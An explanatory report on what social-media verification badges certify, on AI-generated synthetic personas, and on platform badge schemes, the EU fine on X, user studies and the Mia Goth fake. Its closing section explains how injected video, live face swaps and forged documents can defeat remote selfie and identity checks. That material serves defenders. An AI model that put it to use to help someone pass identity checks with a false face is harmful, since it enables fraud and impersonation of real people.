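# Verification badges, synthetic personas and the identity assurance that would help

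## What can a verification badge claim about an account?

A verification badge is a mark, usually a tick beside the account name, that a social network or other online service uses to signal that it has checked something about an account. Platforms introduced badges because anyone can create a profile with a well-known name and any face. The check differs between companies, and sometimes between two badges from the same company, but users see much the same tick.

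The controller of an account is the person or organisation that operates it, whatever name and face it shows. On an ordinary personal account, the controller is the person in the picture. A synthetic persona is an account identity whose face, and often voice and biography, are AI-generated, and whose controller is not shown. A platform can know who controls such an account and still mislead users by giving it a tick, because users can't tell from the tick what the platform checked. The tick could stand for any of six claims.

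| Claim | What the platform asserts | What it would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A known person controls the account | The controller's documents, and that they belong to the controller |
| Authority | The controller may speak for a named organisation | The organisation's own confirmation |
| Humanness | A human is behind the account | That a living person enrolled, whoever it was |
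| Uniqueness | That human has no other verified account on the service | The new enrolment against all earlier ones |
| Likeness | The name and face on the account are the controller's own | The profile against the controller |
| Continuity | The same controller is still there | The controller again, at later dates |

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, an account named "Ida Kroll" shows a woman in her forties who talks to the camera from a kitchen and answers questions about vitamins on behalf of a company, Fennick. Ida Kroll does not exist, and her face and voice are computer-generated. Fennick pays Colin Pratt, a freelance marketer, to run the account. When he applied for a badge, the platform checked his passport, compared it with a live picture of him, and put a tick beside the name "Ida Kroll".

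The identity claim is true because the platform knows which person controls the account and could name him to a court. But users see the tick next to a different name, Ida Kroll, and most would assume she is the person the platform knows.

The claim of authority is also true while the contract runs, but a badge is only as reliable as the checks behind it. Pratt's passport doesn't show that he may speak for Fennick, so if the platform never asked the company, it has no grounds for the claim.

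The claim of humanness is also true, in the modest sense that a human opened the account and answers for it. That human need not write each post, so Pratt may still leave most of the replies to software. Proof-of-personhood schemes aim to establish humanness, usually together with uniqueness, without asking for a name.

A verification badge does not show that each account belongs to a different person. Pratt runs three more verified accounts on the same platform for other clients, each with its own generated face, so a reader who sees four nutrition experts agree may not realize that one marketer runs all four accounts. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one party operates many accounts that pass as separate people. Holding several accounts is not in itself suspect. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), the identity-proofing rules of the US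 National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), allows for a person who acts sometimes as themselves and sometimes for a business. It advises providers to let such a person manage several personas from one account. A provider that permits several accounts per person must keep a record of which accounts share a government identifier. Pratt's platform could link his accounts in the same way, because he submitted his passport for all four.

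Likeness fails outright: neither the name nor the face is Pratt's.

Continuity of control ends in the spring, when Pratt stops running the account and gives the password to an acquaintance. The account's name, face and tick stay the same. Followers might notice if someone replaced a real presenter, but Ida Kroll's face is synthetic, so the new controller can keep generating it. The platform's other findings are also out of date from that day. Its records still name Pratt, and it no longer knows who controls the account, whether that person may speak for Fennick, or how many other accounts they hold.

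The claims are therefore separable but not wholly independent. A sound identity check on a living applicant also shows that the applicant is human at the time of the check, whereas evidence that an applicant is human does not establish who they are. Likeness does not follow from any of the other claims, and generated faces cast more doubt on it than on the others.

### What generators can do with a face

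A presenter like Ida Kroll is easy to make. Google made personal avatars in its video tool, Google Vids, free to all users in November 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *Anyone can create a personal avatar of themselves in Google Vids* (2026). Users need only a selfie and a short voice recording to create a digital likeness that narrates videos in their place. The product page for ElevenLabs' *Creatify Aurora 2.0* advertises 1080p videos of up to 59 seconds in which a talking figure, made from one photograph and one audio clip, blinks, gestures and shows emotion. The photograph can come from an image generator, so the figure need not be based on a real person.

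People's ability to detect such faces varies with age. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, asked 1,664 adults to sort 20 portraits each into real and AI-generated. The real portraits were photographs from a public collection, and the rest were versions made by ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 in July 2025. Participants were right 85% of the time on average. Accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points per year of age among people using phones and by 0.23 among those using computers. A later analysis of the same experiment, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), put accuracy at about 88% for people in their twenties and 66% for those in their sixties.

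These figures probably overstate how well ordinary users can spot generated faces, because the generators are more than a year old, the participants knew that they were looking for fakes, and half of what they saw was fake. The participants also mistook about 14% of the genuine photographs for AI-generated ones. Suppose that one profile picture in a hundred on a real platform is generated. Among 10,000 profiles, viewers of the same skill would correctly flag about 85 of the 100 generated faces and wrongly flag some 1,400 of the 9,900 real ones. Only about 6% of the flagged profiles would have generated faces.

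Training can help people spot generated faces. *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* (Yildirim, 2026) describes an experiment at the Australian National University in which people learned to look for six characteristics of these faces, and some reached near-perfect accuracy. Cloned voices may be harder to detect. In one study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker in 80% of cases. Fakes that combine video, sound and text seem easier to catch than sound or text alone.

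Software can now tell AI-generated faces from real ones better than untrained people can, at least in still portraits. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8% on portraits from the same pool, against 88.5% for adults in their twenties. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 generated portraits but also labeled 22.7% of the real photographs as AI, a problem for a platform that would have to turn those people away.

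Even a perfect detector would leave the likeness claim open, because likeness is a relation between the profile and its controller, which the picture alone cannot establish. A stranger's holiday snapshot is a genuine photograph, but on Pratt's profile it would be just as false as Ida Kroll's face. Somebody who makes a Google Vids avatar of themselves and posts it under their own name is showing a generated face, but it is still their own.

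### Personas that copy a person and personas that depict nobody

A synthetic persona may copy a real person or depict someone who does not exist, and a platform has quite different means of detecting each.

Copying leaves an original. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted a generated video on Instagram in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sits on a group call in a furry hooded suit, as gen-ai.news' *Not even Sam Altman is safe from AI deepfakes on Instagram* (2026) recounted. The clip was a promotional joke in a post, and Wang was not running an account as Altman. But it has the two features that make copies tractable. Altman can object, and anyone who doubts the video can compare it with what he really looks like and ask him whether he took part. An account that used his face as its own would be open to the same objection and the same comparison. (Wang's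 post also marks a limit of any account badge: certainty about who controls an account does not extend to the faces in its videos.)

Ida Kroll is an invented dietitian, so no woman will complain to the platform that someone has stolen her face, and a moderator has no authentic picture to compare with the profile. A search that finds no trace of her outside the platform proves little, since plenty of real private people leave no trace either. Her followers may have bought vitamins on her advice, but they have no particular reason to suspect that she doesn't exist, so user complaints will be a poor way to find such accounts.

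For both kinds of persona, a platform can still compare the face on the profile with the controller's face. Pratt's platform had him in front of a camera and could have done this. But requiring a match for every account would also catch novelists with pen names and teenagers who use a cartoon as their picture. In the introduction to its guidelines, NIST treats anonymous and pseudonymous accounts as appropriate where a service does not need confidence in a person's real-life identity. A platform can accept such accounts without claiming that the picture shows the controller, but giving them a tick becomes a problem if readers take it as that claim.

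### Identity proofing and authentication

Identity has the most developed procedures of the six claims. Identity proofing means establishing, to a stated level of confidence, which real person an applicant is. NIST published the final version of its current guidelines in July 2025, with new controls against forged media. NIST writes them for US federal agencies, but other organisations can choose to adopt them. The guidelines set assurance levels for proofing, and every level uses the same three steps.

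The provider begins with resolution, which singles out one individual among the people it serves. It collects one or two pieces of evidence, such as a passport or driving licence, along with core attributes. Temoshok and colleagues require these attributes to include a government identifier, and recommend that they also include name, date of birth and an address. For Pratt, resolution distinguishes him from other people named Colin Pratt.

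Validation checks whether the evidence, such as a passport, is genuine and unaltered, and whether the details agree with the records of the issuing body or another source traceable to such a body. A crude forgery should fail this check, and so should a person for whom no records exist.

Verification checks that the evidence belongs to the applicant. A thief with someone else's passport would pass both resolution and validation, because the document is authentic and its details are correct. The provider therefore compares the applicant's face with the photograph on the document, by eye or with software. It can also use another approved method, such as sending a code to a validated address or making a tiny bank payment and asking the applicant to report the amount. NIST forbids verifying applicants by quizzing them on personal facts.

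If all three steps succeed, the provider opens an account for the applicant and attaches one or more authenticators to it, such as a password or a cryptographic key on a phone. The procedure establishes only that the applicant is Colin Pratt. No step involves Ida Kroll, so a platform could carry out each one correctly and still put its tick beside her name. The procedure doesn't establish authority either, because Temoshok and colleagues use "person" to mean only natural persons, and their steps do not establish the identity of a company.

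Authentication is separate from proofing and establishes less. NIST's *Digital Identity Model* places proofing at enrolment and authentication at each later login. The user shows control of an authenticator, and the service infers that this is the same user as before. It can do this without ever knowing the user's name, so a pseudonymous account can have good continuity without any identity claim.

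The inference can fail when users share their passwords or keys. The protections in the authentication volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) are designed to prevent theft, and NIST states that they are not aimed at users who willingly give their passwords or keys away. Few technical controls can detect that kind of sharing. When Pratt's acquaintance types in the password, the login succeeds as usual. To detect the change of controller, the platform would need to repeat part of the verification and compare the person now at the keyboard with the one who enrolled.

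### Why a synthetic identity is not a generated face

In fraud prevention, "synthetic" had a settled meaning that concerns records, not pictures. NIST's *Glossary* defines synthetic identity fraud as combining personal information to fabricate a person or entity for dishonest gain. In Temoshok and colleagues' example, somebody opens a credit card under a fake name to create a credit file. The file gives the name a history, so the next company that looks it up finds an apparently established customer, and the fraudster may never need to show a face.

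The same list of threats covers generated video separately, under injection attacks, in which an attacker feeds false media into the checking system. The example is a deepfake video of the person pictured on a stolen driving licence, so the person and the licence are real and only the video is fake.

A synthetic identity and a synthetic persona can occur together, as when a fraudster puts a generated portrait on a forged licence for an invented person. They can also occur separately, and they need different remedies. Against synthetic identities, Temoshok and colleagues recommend checking attributes with authoritative sources, searching death records and comparing the applicant's face with validated evidence. Against injected video, they recommend authenticated cameras, liveness checks, which test for a live person in front of the camera, and analysis of the incoming files for signs of forgery.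 Pratt would pass all these checks honestly because he is a real man with a real passport and his own face. The synthetic part of his account is the profile, which the platform marked with its tick.

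## How do platforms decide who gets a badge, and what do users take it to mean?

Many real platforms ask for less than the passport and live picture that Colin Pratt supplied. Some give a badge to anyone with a subscription and a confirmed phone number, and others give one to people who record a short video or control a website.

### Twitter's badge for notable accounts

Twitter, which became X in July 2023, introduced its blue badge in 2009 to help users tell public figures' real accounts from imitations. X's *Legacy Verification policy* sets out the last version of the rules, which required an account to be authentic, notable and active. To show authenticity, an applicant could send a photograph of a passport or driving licence, confirm an email address at an official domain, or point to an official website that mentioned the account. Individuals could use an employer's website or email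 only if Twitter had already verified the employer. A reporter's badge might therefore depend on her newspaper's badge rather than on her own identity documents.

Twitter's reviewers assessed notability, which is not one of the six claims. Fortune (2021) reported that a company had to meet two of three conditions: a presence in public indices such as Google Trends or a stock exchange, at least three featured mentions in the news within six months, or a follower count in the top 0.1% of active accounts in its region. The notability requirement kept out most people, even genuine ones, but it gave reviewers a public record to compare with the account. An invented person like Ida Kroll would have had trouble producing such a record.

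Twitter excluded parody accounts, unofficial fan pages and fictional characters from verification, unless the character was directly affiliated with a verified company or entertainment production. If Twitter had verified Fennick, the company might have sought a badge for Ida Kroll under that exception. The badge would have supported a claim of authority, since Fennick was responsible for the account, but readers would have seen the same tick that appeared beside a real dietitian's name.

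Controllers could lose the badge if they changed the account's name or handle, let the account fall idle, or left the public office that had qualified them. Twitter could see all of these changes, but Pratt's handover of his password would not have caused any of them.

About 300,000 accounts held the badge under the old system, according to Fortune (2023). When the company removed it in April 2023, Beyoncé and Pope Francis lost theirs, and so did big-city transit systems, national parks and official weather trackers.

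### X's blue, gold and grey ticks

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and within weeks began selling the blue tick for $8 a month. On 10 November somebody opened an account in the name of Eli Lilly, the American drug maker, paid for a tick and announced that insulin was now free. Eli Lilly's real handle was @LillyPad, so the impostor's @EliLillyandCo looked more official. The post stayed up for hours, and Eli Lilly apologised from its real account to people who had seen it. The company's shares fell by about 4% the next day, but share prices move for many reasons, so the fall is poor evidence of how many people believed the post. The impostor needed only a company's name and logo and a means of payment, not a generated face.

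Twitter suspended sales and relaunched the tick in December with new criteria and a separate gold mark for businesses. Search Engine Journal's *Twitter’s New Verification System Has Blue & Gold Checkmarks* described the relaunch as an attempt to correct the problems of the first launch. Shortly before the relaunch, Musk had promised that staff would manually authenticate every verified account before its tick appeared (Fortune, 2022).

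To get a blue tick on X, an account currently needs a Premium or Premium+ subscription, a display name, a profile photo, a confirmed phone number and activity within the past 30 days. It must also show no signs of deception, spam or platform manipulation, and no recent change of name, handle or photo. Staff review the account against these criteria. They do not include an identity check, and X states that the tick does not mean it has verified the holder's ID. Premium subscribers can separately opt for an ID check.

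Pratt could get a blue tick for Ida Kroll in this way without showing his passport to anyone. His main risk would be the rule against misleading accounts, but a reviewer who sees a plausible woman's name and profile has little reason to suspect a breach. X suspends the tick whenever a subscriber changes the name, handle or photo, and restores it after a new review. That would have hampered a common trick, in which someone gets a tick under one name and then switches to a celebrity's, but it would not catch a handover like Pratt's.

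The blue tick is therefore only weak evidence for any of the six claims. A phone number and a payment record may help X trace whoever controls an account later, and they raise the cost of running thousands of accounts. But one person can hold several phone numbers, and software can run an account that a human has paid for.

The gold tick marks an official organisation. Applicants fill in a form, pay, and wait for a review. Under the rules X published in 2024, they received the paid features at once but did not yet get a gold or grey tick. An organisation with a gold tick can also give its staff and sub-brands a small affiliation badge, as X explains in its guide to profile labels. This badge shows the organisation's profile picture and is good evidence of authority, because the organisation confirms the link and readers can see which organisation it is. If Pratt's platform had offered such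 a badge, Fennick could have vouched for the account and users could have seen who employed the woman in the kitchen.

Grey ticks are for governments and international bodies. X's *About grey checkmark* lists who qualifies, from heads of state and members of parliament down to local agencies. Applicants upload identification documents or link a government email address, and X reviews the account. The tick lapses when the holder leaves office, so an outgoing US president loses it on inauguration day. If an election result is disputed, X withholds the tick from the incoming head of state until the outcome is clear. The grey tick is the only one of X's ticks with a published rule tying it to a person's current position, so it arguably gives assurance of continuity as well as authority.

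X also lets users label their own accounts as parody, fan or commentary accounts, but someone who wants to mislead can leave the label off.

### Meta's paid badge and its free one

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began selling badges in February 2023, three months after the Eli Lilly affair. At first it promised a much firmer check than Twitter's. According to the launch material reproduced in MacRumors' *Facebook Announces $12/Month 'Meta Verified' Subscription Service* (2023), the badge would confirm "you're the real you", and Meta would authenticate the account with a government ID.

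At the end of 2024, Meta's terms were still strict. Applicants had to provide a government ID that matched the name and photo on their profile, and in some regions they might also have to submit a selfie video. Subscribers who wanted to change their username or date of birth had to repeat the process. On paper, these rules covered both identity and likeness, and Pratt would have failed on both.

Meta has since loosened the wording. In November 2026 it was offering the features of Meta Verified within Meta One, a broader subscription with more AI features. Under the published terms, Meta "may" ask for a government ID, and the ID "may" have to match the profile's name and photo. The badge now means that Meta verified the profile based on the holder's activity on its services, or on information or documents the holder provided. A badge may therefore rest on a passport that matches the face on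 the profile or only on a history of activity, and users cannot tell which. Meta may still demand an ID from nearly everyone, but it no longer commits to doing so in its terms.

A higher price does not buy a stronger check. Meta's four plans for creators run from $14.99 to $499.99 a month, and all list the same verified badge; the more expensive ones add faster support, more prominence in search and extra links. Accounts that Meta verified under its earlier requirements keep their badges, so a blue badge on Instagram could date from an older, free scheme, the strict terms of 2024 or the looser ones of 2026.

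On 24 July 2026 Meta added a free badge for ordinary Facebook profiles. According to Meta's *Introducing Facebook Verified* (2026), the user records a short video selfie, and the company compares it with the photos already on the profile. Applicants must be at least 18, be in good standing under Meta's rules on fraud and deception, and show no signs of inauthentic behaviour. The badge will initially appear on profiles and in Marketplace, Dating and Groups, where strangers deal with one another. Business Pages and accounts in Facebook's professional mode cannot have it.

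Meta says the badge shows that a real person is behind the profile, but cautions that it neither endorses that person nor guarantees their trustworthiness. The announcement mentions no identity document, so the person's legal name remains unconfirmed. Of the six claims, the check supports humanness and part of likeness, since the face in the video should match the face in the photos. How much support it gives depends on where those photos came from, because someone who generates both the photos and the video may produce a perfect match.

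PPC Land, a marketing news site, noted that Meta published no match thresholds, failure rates or rules on how long it keeps the videos. According to the site, a long photo history also makes a better reference than a few recent uploads, but users see the same badge in either case. Users verify once and then carry the badge across Facebook. Meta's announcement does not mention repeating the check later or comparing new applicants with existing badge holders. Without these steps, Meta cannot vouch that the same person still controls an account or that each person has only one badge.

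### LinkedIn's and Bluesky's approach

LinkedIn verifies identity and workplace separately, while other platforms tend to combine them in one tick. To verify identity, a member submits a government ID to an outside company, such as Persona or CLEAR depending on the country, which checks it, often against a selfie. To verify a workplace, the member enters a code sent to a company email address or presents a digital credential from the employer. Readers who open the details on a profile can see which of the two checks the member has completed.

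The split matches the distinction between identity and authority fairly well. A code shows that the member could read a Fennick mailbox on a certain day. That establishes affiliation, but not permission to speak for the company or who reads the mailbox a year later. The identity check, like the one Pratt passed, does not settle the question of likeness.

Bluesky, a smaller social network, started without ticks and used domain names instead. Account holders can use a web domain as their handle by placing their account's identifying code in the domain's public records or in a file on the website. Bluesky's software checks the code, so no staff member has to examine a document. Only someone who controls the domain can add the code. If an account's handle is a newspaper's own web address, readers therefore have good evidence that the newspaper runs the account or has approved it. The domain's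 owner can break the link by removing the code.

The method depends on readers knowing the right address. Pratt could register a domain such as idakroll.com for a few dollars, and the handle would prove that he controls the domain but nothing about a dietitian. An impostor could also register a misspelt version of a company's name.

In April 2025 Bluesky added a blue tick for accounts that it judges authentic and notable, much as Twitter used to. It also appointed trusted verifiers, including The New York Times, that can give ticks to their own journalists, and it reviews the ticks they grant. A reporter's badge again depends on her newspaper, but readers can now tap it to see which organisation issued it.

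### The badges compared

The table below lists a claim only where the published check is relevant to it. It omits uniqueness because none of the checks described above compares a new applicant with all earlier ones.

| Badge | Evidence taken | Who checks | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's legacy blue badge (to April 2023) | ID, official email or official website, plus press coverage or similar | Twitter's staff | Identity or authority, depending on the route; likeness in part |
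| X, blue | Payment, phone number, complete and active profile | X's reviewers | None firmly |
| X, blue with optional ID check | As above, plus identity document | X | Identity |
| X, gold and affiliation | Application, payment; the organisation's own list of affiliates | X for the organisation, the organisation for affiliates | Authority |
| X, grey | Identity document or government email | X's reviewers | Authority; identity if X sees a document; continuity of office |
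| Meta's paid badge, 2024 terms | Payment, government ID matching name and photo, selfie video in some regions | Meta | Identity, likeness |
| Meta's paid badge, 2026 terms | Payment, and activity, information or documents | Meta | Identity and likeness if Meta asks for a matching ID; otherwise unclear |
| Facebook Verified | Video selfie compared with profile photos | Meta | Humanness; likeness of the face but not the name |
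| LinkedIn, identity | Government ID, often with a selfie | Outside identity companies | Identity |
| LinkedIn, workplace | Code sent to work email, or employer's credential | LinkedIn, relying on the employer | Authority in part (affiliation) |
| Bluesky, domain handle | Code placed on a web domain | Software | Authority, for the domain's owner; continuity of control over the domain |
| Bluesky, blue tick | Notability and authenticity, or a trusted verifier's word | Bluesky or the named verifier | Authority; identity in part |

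### The European Commission's decision on X's tick

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms. It was the first fine under the Act, and it covered three breaches. The Commission objected to the blue tick, found X's public archive of advertisements incomplete and hard to use, and said X had obstructed researchers who wanted public data. According to the news site Brussels Signal (2026), €45 million of the fine was for the tick.

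Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, reports the Commission's finding that any user could buy the tick, that X did not verify buyers, and that this left other users more exposed to fraud and manipulation. The Commission treated this as deceptive design, which the DSA forbids. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, in *X fined €120m for breaches of EU Digital Services Act*, the Commission accepted that platforms may leave their users unverified but concluded that they may not falsely claim to have verified them.

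The Commission relied on the history of the badge in its reasoning. In a passage that Tech Policy Press quotes, it found that X had "departed from a system of pro-active and ex ante confirmation of identity", meaning that Twitter used to confirm who people were before giving them the badge and X stopped doing so. According to another analysis in Tech Policy Press, the Commission also compared X's process with standards across the industry. That comparison is now weaker, because Meta's 2026 terms also allow a badge without a document. Disclosure doesn't distinguish the two companies either, since both explain on their sales pages what the badge is based on.

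The European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025) was at first a restricted document. Republicans on the Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives obtained a copy by subpoena and released it in January 2026, and the Commission published its own 181-page version in May, as MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026) reported. The Republicans called the decision censorship and singled out one of its examples, a Donald Duck parody account with a blue tick. They are partly right. The example is weak evidence that a particular user was misled, because hardly anyone who sees the account will think X has verified that it belongs to Donald Duck. It is better evidence that X's tick no longer indicates a verified identity, which the Commission also had to show.

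X concedes on its help page that the tick reflects a subscription and not an ID check. It disputes that users are deceived, partly because it says it told them. Verdict reported that, while the investigation was still open, X issued a notice that since April 2023 the tick had gone to "active, secure, and non-deceptive" subscribers regardless of their notability. According to the second analysis in Tech Policy Press, X did too little to inform users, and did it too late. X announced the changes piecemeal in posts and did not set them out in a help page until July 2024. In the analysis's view, a clear notice to every user would probably have spared X the charge of deception. The analysis quotes Grok, X's own chatbot, as saying that X never sent one. A chatbot's answer is weak evidence of what its owner sent to users, but the argument holds without it, because someone who saw a tick in a reply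 in 2023 had no reason to look for a help page about it.

X and Musk took the case to the EU's General Court. Heise's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations* lists three actions filed on 16 February 2026, one of them by Musk. X alleges a superficial investigation, serious procedural errors, breaches of its rights of defence and a "tortured interpretation" of the law, according to Briefly's *Digital Services Act*.

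Bloomberg's *Musk’s X to Alter Verification System in Europe, Commission Says* (2026) reports that X submitted remedies for the tick in March 2026, and that a Commission spokesman said the Commission would assess them but gave no details. As one result, X now calls holders of the blue tick "Premium" instead of "verified" in the European Economic Area (the EU together with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). X's page on the change assures readers that "it's business as usual" while the appeal runs. The Commission accepted an action plan from X on 16 July 2026, according to its announcement, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). That plan covers the other breaches, on advertising and researchers' access to data; the decision had set a separate, shorter deadline for the tick.

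The new word removes the most literal falsehood, but it may do less for users scrolling past a small blue mark that Twitter spent more than a decade teaching people to read differently. BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, argued in 2026 that X had changed the meaning of the badge but not its appearance, and that users still call accounts with the tick verified. It also complained that scammers can buy credibility and wider reach for as little as $3 a month. That price is wrong, or at least misleading, because X's cheapest tier does not include the tick. BEUC's impression that nearly all of the dubious investment accounts in a feed carry the tick is not based on a count.

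### What user studies found

Whether the tick deceives people depends on what they think X has checked. Two academic studies from the United States are relevant to this, and both predate the Commission's decision.

*Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?* (Vaidya, Votipka and colleagues, 2019) reports two online experiments on whether people confuse an account's authenticity with the credibility of its message. The experiments, run a year apart with 748 and 2,041 participants, showed people tweets from unfamiliar accounts with or without the original Twitter badge. Participants mostly did not confuse the two, and the badge had no significant effect on their willingness to share a tweet or act on what it said.

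If a tick doesn't change what people do, selling it is unlikely to harm them, but the experiment offers X only limited support on this point because it used unfamiliar accounts. When readers don't recognise a name, the account isn't impersonating anyone they know, and learning that it is authentic gives them little reason to believe it. The impostor in the Eli Lilly case used a name that people already knew. Readers of such an account need to know whether it really belongs to the company, and a tick appears to confirm that it does. The experiment also suggests that most participants understood what the badge meant at the time, which was that the account's owner had been authenticated. If users still believed this after X began selling the tick, they were wrong.

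For *Account Verification on Social Media*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 299 people while Twitter's badges were changing. They asked the sample, which was chosen to reflect the US population, what platforms require before they verify an account. More than half misunderstood Twitter's criteria for the blue tick, and over 80% misunderstood those for the new gold and grey ticks. Older people and those with weaker digital skills were perhaps modestly more likely to get the criteria wrong. In a sample this size, sampling error alone is about six percentage points either way for a figure near 50%, so the true share who misunderstood the blue tick is probably around half or more.

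The same researchers looked at who was buying ticks. They identified 2.85 million accounts from 15 million English-language tweets posted in October 2022, then recorded which had a tick in November, just before the paid scheme began, and again in January 2023. Accounts that promoted cryptocurrencies, posted conservative political content or wrote favourably about Musk were disproportionately likely to have gained one, so the tick had become an unintended clue to its holder's interests and views.

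The studies give decent support to the Commission's central point that many users did not know what the tick meant after the change. They offer less evidence that this misunderstanding led to harm. A person can misunderstand the criteria harmlessly, for instance by thinking that X demands less than it does. Vaidya and colleagues measured sharing and acting but not whether people mistook an impostor for the real person or organisation. Xiao and colleagues surveyed people within months of the change, when confusion was probably highest. Three years of jokes and news stories about paid ticks may since have taught some users what the tick means.

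X's change of wording in Europe would allow a more direct test. Researchers could show two groups the same profile with the blue tick, describe its holder as "verified" to one group and "Premium" to the other, and ask what X had checked. They could also show both groups the real accounts of well-known companies next to impostors and count how often each group picks the wrong one. If the groups gave the same answers, the Commission would have grounds to ask X to change the badge itself as well as the wording.

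### The badged fan account of October 2026

A badge can mislead journalists, as a case on Instagram shows. The actress Mia Goth filed for divorce on 6 October 2026. Within days, an account called @miagoth_, with a blue badge and about a million followers, posted a picture of her in a T-shirt with the words "My ex is my biggest fan". Goth had never worn the shirt. The picture was AI-generated and she has no social media accounts, her representatives told the technology publication The Verge, which reported the case on 13 October. Several outlets, including People and OK!, had already covered the post as though it were hers, according to gen-ai.news' summary of The Verge's report, *Actress Mia Goth says it’s ‘incomprehensible’ that Instagram allowed an AI image* (2026). Bryant (2026), in *Mia Goth Calls Out Instagram for Allowing AI Images of Her*, attributes the mistake partly to the badge.

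AsiaOne's *Mia Goth criticises Meta after AI-manipulated image falsely show her mocking Shia* (2026) points out that the profile described itself as a fan page. Anyone who opened the profile could have seen this, and journalists had every reason to check. That they missed or discounted the description supports the Commission's general view of how people read ticks, though the case concerns Meta, not X. However, the handle, follower count and timing also made the post convincing, so the mistake can't be attributed to the badge alone.

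Goth's team had complained to Instagram more than once. Her spokeswoman, Christine Tripicchio, told The Verge it was disconcerting that a fan account could qualify for a blue tick, according to The A.V. Club's *Mia Goth would like to know why Instagram allows AI Mia Goth*. Meta then removed the account. AsiaOne reported that Meta cited a violation of its terms, and International Business Times UK's *Mia Goth's Viral 'My Ex Is My Biggest Fan' Photo Was AI* (2026) specifies impersonation.

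How the account got its badge is less clear. The A.V. Club blames the sale of verification, as does gen-ai.news' *Nobody is safe from celebrity AI deepfakes* (2026). The latter summarises a second report in The Verge and adds that fakes of other celebrities, including Taylor Swift, also circulate on Instagram. Paid verification is a plausible explanation, but it is unproven. Under Meta's 2024 terms, a fan would have needed an ID that matched Goth's name and face. The 2026 terms could allow a badge based on an account's activity, and this page is very active, with a million followers. Meta may also have granted the badge under still older rules, or the controller may have passed an honest check and changed the profile later.

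In any of these cases, Meta may have known exactly who ran the page. The page's claims to likeness and authority were false because the face belonged to somebody else, who had not agreed to its use. Instagram labels some profiles as AI-generated, but the label doesn't show whether a real woman has consented. Meta also sells subscribers proactive monitoring for accounts that impersonate them, but Goth could not have bought it because a subscriber needs a Facebook or Instagram account to protect.

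## How can a generated face pass a selfie or identity-document check?

When X, Meta or LinkedIn checks an applicant's document or selfie, the company sees only what the applicant's phone sends. Banks use the same kind of remote check to open accounts and call the process "know your customer", or KYC. Most of the evidence on how remote checks fail comes from banking and from government laboratories, because social networks publish little about their own checks.

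### The links of a remote check

*Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) divides a remote identity check into three subsystems, which validate the document, compare the faces and look for fakes. The table adds the capture step before them and the decision step after, because an attacker can exploit those too.

| Link | What happens | What the provider takes for granted |
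|---|---|---|
| Capture | A phone or webcam records the document and the applicant's face | The pictures come from a real camera, at that moment |
| Document check | Software, sometimes with a human reviewer, examines the picture of the document | A forgery has visible flaws or conflicts with official records |
| Face comparison | Software measures how closely the selfie resembles a reference picture, usually the portrait on the document | The reference shows the right person, and nobody else could produce a face so like it |
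| Liveness check | Software looks for signs that a living person is in front of the camera | Fakes differ from live faces in ways the software can recognise |
| Decision | The provider combines the results and accepts the applicant, rejects them or allows another try | The thresholds suit the risk, and somebody notices repeated attempts |

Suppose Pratt's platform becomes suspicious in the summer and asks the controller of "Ida Kroll" to repeat the check. By then Pratt's acquaintance is running the account, and he borrows Pratt's passport. The passport is genuine, so it passes the document check. He also uses generated video of Pratt's face. If the video is a good likeness, the face comparison succeeds too, and only the capture and liveness links can still stop him.

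A fraudster can forge a passport with his own portrait beside an invented name, then record a genuine selfie. He is a live person in front of a real camera and his face matches the portrait, so only the document check can catch him. Attackers can choose which checks they have to beat, so a provider with one weak check gains little from the strength of the others.

### Why a good copy should match

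Face-comparison software converts two faces into lists of numbers that represent their appearance, then calculates how similar the lists are. It reports a match if the similarity is above a set threshold. The software's false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that it wrongly reports as matches.

The US Department of Homeland Security tested commercial products for the main steps of a remote identity check in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, and face comparison did best. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, ten of the 16 face comparison systems met all of the department's minimum thresholds and five met its stricter goals. The median system made 11 times as many false matches when impostors were demographically similar to the people they claimed to be, and only seven of the 16 kept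 that rate acceptably low. Even these false matches can be rare. Shufti, one of the vendors that did well, says its system made 50 in 250,000 such comparisons.

Those figures describe people who presented their own faces. They don't cover a generated copy of Pratt's face. The software checks whether two pictures show the same face, so it should accept a good copy. A more accurate system would require a closer copy but would still accept it. NIST relies on this in building a benchmark for deepfake detectors. It makes face swaps and uses face-verification systems to confirm that they are realistic enough to include. Face comparison is therefore good protection against a stranger with a stolen passport, but detecting a forged face requires a separate step.

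### Fakes in front of the camera and fakes behind it

In a presentation attack, someone shows a false face or document to a genuine camera. The false face may be a printed photograph, a video on another screen or a mask. The camera also records physical traces of the fake, such as the flatness of paper, the glare of a screen or the edge of a mask. Liveness software can run a passive check, which looks for these traces in an ordinary selfie. It can also run an active check, which prompts the applicant to blink, turn their head or follow some other instruction.

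In an injection attack, the attacker inserts false media into the data stream between the camera and the checking software. The video has no paper texture or screen glare because no camera filmed it from paper or a screen, so software that looks only for those traces will not detect it. The provider has to check whether the stream came from a real camera on a device that nobody has tampered with, and whether the video itself shows signs of generation.

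Active checks help against injected recordings because a video made in advance can't respond to a randomly chosen instruction. They are weaker against a live face swap, in which software replaces the attacker's face with someone else's as he moves. When the attacker turns his head as instructed, the false face turns too. The liveness check correctly detects that a living person responded, but it can miss that the face on the screen belongs to someone else.

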